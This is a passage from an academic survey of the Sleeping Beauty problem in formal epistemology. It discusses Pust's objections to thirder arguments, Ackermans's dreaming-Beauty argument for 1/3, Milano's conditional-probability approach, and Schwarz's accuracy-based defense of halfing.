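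Ravi can set aside the fact that he is awake and give 1/4 to each combination of coin result and nap day. Being awake rules out a Sunday nap after heads, so his credence in heads becomes 1/3. This is the same calculation as Beauty's, and if he had napped on Sunday after heads, he would still be unconscious. But Pust need not object to Ravi's calculation, because Ravi could have had the same four credences on Thursday, about the coin result and the day he would nap. He could then have reached 1/3 by ordinary conditionalization on the bell's waking him.

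Beauty cannot do the same, because if the coin lands heads, her week contains both a Monday awake and a Tuesday asleep, whereas Ravi's Saturday nap and Sunday nap belong to two different ways the weekend might go. Her closest restatement of H2 as a claim about the whole week is "the coin landed heads, and I sleep through Tuesday". That claim is also true on the Monday after heads, when she is awake, so her waking cannot rule it out.

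## Whether updating over time can reach one third

Pust objects to synchronic updating because it starts from probabilities that nobody in Beauty's position could hold as credences. A thirder could avoid this objection by finding a moment when Beauty is conscious and actually has a credence of 1/4 in H2, from which she could then update in the ordinary way. The philosopher Lennart Ackermans provides such a moment by supposing that Beauty dreams.

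### A Beauty who dreams

In the version that Ackermans presented in June 2026, Beauty has a lucid dream early on Monday and again early on Tuesday, however the coin lands. She knows that she is dreaming, remembers the plan, and reasons as well as she does when awake. Later each day the experimenters wake her, unless it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. They erase her memory on Monday night whatever the result, so she can't tell a Tuesday dream from a Monday one.

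While she dreams, her credence in heads should be 1/2. It was 1/2 on Sunday, and she would be having this dream whichever way the coin landed. The two days are equally likely because the dreams feel the same. She also has no reason yet to connect the day with the coin, even though she knows when the experimenters will wake her. Ackermans illustrated this last point in 2024. Suppose you are unsure whether it is Monday. Someone tosses a coin out of sight and says that in a minute she will raise her hand if it is Monday or the coin landed tails, and otherwise won't. Until the minute is up, you have no reason to change your mind about the day or the coin.

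Dreaming Beauty therefore gives H1, H2, T1 and T2 a credence of 1/4 each. When the experimenters wake her, she conditionalizes, and her credence in heads becomes 1/3. These are Horgan's numbers, but in this version Beauty holds each of them as a credence at some time.

Part of the argument works even if the two days are not equally likely. If dreaming Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2 and she assigns any of that credence to H2, then waking must lower her credence in heads below 1/2. This is a problem for Lewisian halfers, who accept conditionalization. For her credence in heads to be 1/2 after waking, while treating the two days as equally likely, Beauty would have to be 2/3 confident of heads during the dream, before the coin had made any difference to her.

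In 2008 Pust assumed that Beauty must be certain of "I am conscious now only if the experimenters woke me today". Dreaming Beauty is conscious and does not know whether they will wake her, so she need not be certain of it. According to Ackermans, the argument also avoids Pust's 2013 and 2014 objections, because those concern synchronic updating. Beauty does not bracket any information here, and she does not need degrees of support that no one could hold as credences.

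### Learning that H2 is false but never that it is true

If the coin lands heads, Beauty stays asleep when her Tuesday dream ends, so she never discovers that H2 is true. In 2003, Darren Bradley used this feature of the original problem against an argument by Cian Dorr. In Dorr's version, the experimenters wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands, but after heads they use a weaker drug, and on Tuesday her memories of Monday return after a minute. If no memories return, she can rule out H2 and lower her credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3. Bradley replied that the original Beauty, unlike Dorr's, could not have learned that H2 was true.

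Like the original Beauty, Ackermans's Beauty cannot learn H2. But one might still doubt that she should conditionalize on H2's falsehood when she could never have learned that it was true. Ackermans answers with an example. Suppose a prisoner knows that it is June but has no idea of the date. His captor tosses a coin and will kill him in five seconds if it landed heads, unless today is June 1. Five seconds pass and he is alive.

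The prisoner could never have learned that he was dead, but his survival is surely strong evidence for tails. Conditionalizing lowers his credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/31. To keep it at 1/2, he would have to move all his credence in the other heads possibilities to "heads and June 1", which would make him more than half sure that it is June 1. This seems to answer the objection decisively, at least where the person was conscious and uncertain beforehand, as dreaming Beauty is.

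### Whether the dream changes the case

A halfer could accept 1/3 for a Beauty who dreams and keep 1/2 for one who does not. Ackermans points out that Elga and Lewis never said Beauty's sleep was dreamless, and that Horgan is the only author he knows of who did. But his main reply relies on evidentialism, the view that a person's evidence alone determines which credences are rational for her. A Beauty who has dreamed has one extra piece of evidence, her memory of the dream. Since she dreams on both days however the coin lands, the memory is not evidence about the coin. So the two Beauties should have the same credence.

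A halfer who divides the probability of heads among the times when Beauty is conscious will disagree. On that view, the Tuesday dream matters because it adds a time when Beauty could be conscious if the coin landed heads. But then a woman who wakes and can't recall whether she was just dreaming would have to work out whether she was before deciding how confident to be about the coin. That is hard to believe, though a halfer who rejects evidentialism may accept it.

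Ackermans's argument works only if the experimenters erase Beauty's memory after heads as well as tails. In many versions of the problem, including the one in Pust's *No Double-Halfer Embarrassment* (2023), they erase it only after tails. A Beauty who dreamed on Tuesday after heads would then remember Monday, so a dreaming Beauty with no such memory could already rule out H2. Ackermans accepts that his argument does not apply to this version. But it would be odd if Beauty's answer on Monday depended on whether the experimenters planned to erase her memory that evening after heads, when she would sleep until Wednesday anyway.

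### Pust's argument against updating on "today"

Even with the dream, Beauty has to update on a self-locating statement, "the experimenters woke me today". Pust argued in 2012 that this kind of updating over time is impossible. To conditionalize on a statement, one must already have had credences involving it. But if a thought about "today" expresses a proposition that one can grasp only at that moment, Beauty could not have had a credence at eleven in what she learns at one o'clock. According to Ackermans, Pust argued for the same conclusion on each of the three main accounts of such thoughts.

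If Pust is right, Beauty also cannot conditionalize on "today is Monday", so learning it does not require her to raise her credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3. Double halfers want this result. Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, counts Pust as a double halfer based on the 2012 paper and, citing private communication, reports that Pust favors a diachronic reason for the position. "The coin lands heads" is not about today, so a halfer of this kind can say that Beauty had a credence in it on Sunday and has since learned nothing she could use to revise it.

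In a 2023 paper, Pust defends double halfers against a puzzle from Michael Titelbaum. Suppose the experimenters also toss a coin on Tuesday, and the result affects nothing. How confident should Beauty be, on waking, that today's coin will land heads? A double halfer gives 1/2 to the possibility that it is Monday and today's coin will land heads. If she gives 1/4 to today being Tuesday, she must add 1/8 for heads on Tuesday, so her total confidence in heads is 5/8, even though the coin is fair and has not yet been tossed. Pust replies that direct inference supports both 1/2 and 5/8, depending on whether one starts from the chances for a single toss or for a whole experiment, so it does not settle the matter for either side.

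Ackermans's simplest answer to the 2012 argument is that "today" refers to a whole day. If so, "they wake me today" expresses the same proposition at eleven and at one, and Beauty can have a credence in it at both times. She also knows it is still the same day, because she has exactly one dream each morning. Someone who loses track of time around midnight could not rely on this.

Ackermans has another answer for those who insist that such propositions last only a moment. Suppose that at noon Ravi does not know what day it is, and that his grocer closes only on Mondays. His credence that the shop is open today is 6/7. Five minutes later he learns that it is Monday or Tuesday, and his credence should fall to 1/2. Ackermans explains this by having Ravi imagine that he had learned it at noon, conditionalize his noon credences on it, and keep the result, since nothing relevant changed in those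 five minutes. Beauty can do the same with her waking. Although the conditionalizing then happens at a single moment, it does not bring back the problem that Pust found in Horgan's argument, because it starts from credences that Beauty actually had and she could have learned in a dream that the experimenters would wake her.

In 2021, Pust raised a broader doubt about whether a rational person can ever gain knowledge without losing any. That doubt applies here too, because when Beauty wakes, she loses her certainty that she is dreaming. Ackermans's conditions for ordinary updating require her to keep all her certainties, and he meets them by considering only some of her beliefs. This seems harmless, because the beliefs he omits have no bearing on the coin, and Ravi's beliefs about his own uncertainty would have to be omitted in the same way.

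### Milano's starting probabilities

Silvia Milano's *Bayesian Beauty* reaches 1/3 without dreams. It starts from probabilities assigned *supposing* that today is Monday or Tuesday. Beauty is certain to be awake supposing that it is Monday, and has a 1/2 probability of being awake supposing that it is Tuesday. If the two days are equally likely, each combination of coin result and day has probability 1/4, as in Horgan's argument, and conditionalizing on being awake gives heads a probability of 1/3.

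On Sunday, Beauty is certain that today is neither Monday nor Tuesday, so these are not her Sunday credences. Milano compares her to someone packing for Vienna, who decides whether to take a sweater by asking how likely it is to be chilly, given that today is the day of the visit. The traveler can ask this even though she knows that today is not that day.

Ackermans classes Milano's argument, like Horgan's, as synchronic. This is hasty in one respect, because Beauty could work out all of these conditional probabilities on Sunday without bracketing anything she knows. Her certainty on Sunday that she is conscious doesn't settle whether she would be conscious supposing that today were Tuesday, since she gives that supposition a credence of 0.

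But the comparison with Vienna covers only part of the calculation. On Sunday, Beauty can say how likely she is to be awake on Monday and how likely on Tuesday. She has no basis then for weighing the two days against each other as candidates for "today", because only someone who has lost track of the day faces that question. Ackermans's Beauty faces it while she dreams and forms credences about it, whereas Milano's Beauty faces it only once she wakes, when she already knows that H2 is false. So Milano replaces Horgan's bracketing with a supposition, and Pust could still ask why that supposition should leave open whether Beauty is conscious.

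### Schwarz's defense of halfing

A halfer can also argue, as Schwarz did against Horgan in 2008, that Beauty should not start from credences of one quarter, because she should trust her Sunday credence in heads. This assumes that she has learned nothing relevant since Sunday. On Tuesday she has already been awake once, but Schwarz regards her Tuesday state as coming directly from her Sunday state, since the experimenters have erased everything in between.

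Milano's account of why Beauty's credence may change suggests a reply. On Sunday, Beauty is sure that she will be awake on Monday. When she wakes, she learns only that she is awake *today*. If she also learned that today is Monday, her credence would return to 1/2. So she disagrees with her earlier self only because she has lost track of the day.

In *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, Schwarz (2025) asks which update rule Beauty should expect, on Sunday, to bring her later credences closest to the truth. In ordinary cases the answer is conditionalization. If Beauty considered only Monday morning, she would do best to wake up certain that it is Monday, with a credence of 1/2 in heads. But if the coin lands tails, she would have the same credences on Tuesday and be badly wrong about the day. Schwarz concludes that both awakenings should count.

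He gives the single awakening after heads a weight of 1/2 and the two after tails 1/4 each. The most accurate credences are then 1/2 in H1 and 1/4 each in T1 and T2. When Beauty learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads rises to 2/3, as Lewis said. If each awakening after tails had the full weight of 1/2 instead, the method would give a credence of 1/3 in heads. So the result depends on whether one averages or adds the accuracy of her credences at the two awakenings after tails.

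To defend averaging, Schwarz imagines Fred, whom a machine will copy to one moon after heads and to two moons after tails. Adding would make Fred wake up 2/3 confident of tails, which Schwarz finds wrong. But he also notes that Fred's evidence arguably supports heads to degree 1/2, because after heads there is no Fred on the second moon. An evidentialist can agree with Schwarz about Fred without accepting averaging, so the example does little to show that averaging is right for Beauty.

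Schwarz's defense does not help Pust. He agrees with thirders that Beauty's evidence supports heads to degree 1/3, and with Horgan, against Pust, that H2 can have a positive probability, adding that Beauty "could be dreaming". He disagrees with thirders about whether rational credence must match present evidence. He thinks it need not, because losing information is a defect and Beauty should do what she can to limit the damage.

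Ackermans objects that Schwarz's method gives different answers depending on when the experimenters erase Beauty's memory. If they also erase her memory of Monday when the coin lands heads, she will wake on Wednesday remembering nothing since Sunday, and her Wednesday credences will also count in the average.

| When the experimenters erase her memory | Heads on waking, by Schwarz's method |
|---|---|
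| Monday night, only after tails (Schwarz) | 1/2 |
| Monday night, after either result (Lewis) | 1/3 |
| Monday night after either result, and Tuesday night after tails (Elga) | 3/7 |

Ackermans also imagines that after tails the experimenters wake Beauty on a million days and immediately tell her the date on all but the first two. The method clearly goes wrong here, since it would require her to be about 99.9998% confident of heads when she wakes and isn't told the date. This is because the days on which she is told the date take up almost all the probability of tails.

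He repairs it by averaging only over awakenings that Beauty cannot tell apart. This gives 1/2 in every version without dreams, but 1/3 when she dreams on both days and the experimenters erase her memory after either result. Ackermans considers this the best defense of Lewisian halfing because it gives a halfer a reason to treat the dreaming case differently. He then argues that a Beauty who cares about accuracy should also count the accuracy of her credences later on Monday, after she learns what day it is. If she weights both stages equally and uses a standard measure of accuracy, her best credence in heads on waking is about 0.42.

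The exact figure depends on the weights and the measure. Schwarz could refuse to count the later stage, but he says he has no fully general rule for which future credences matter. Without one, he has no clear reason to count Beauty's credences when she wakes and ignore those she has an hour later.
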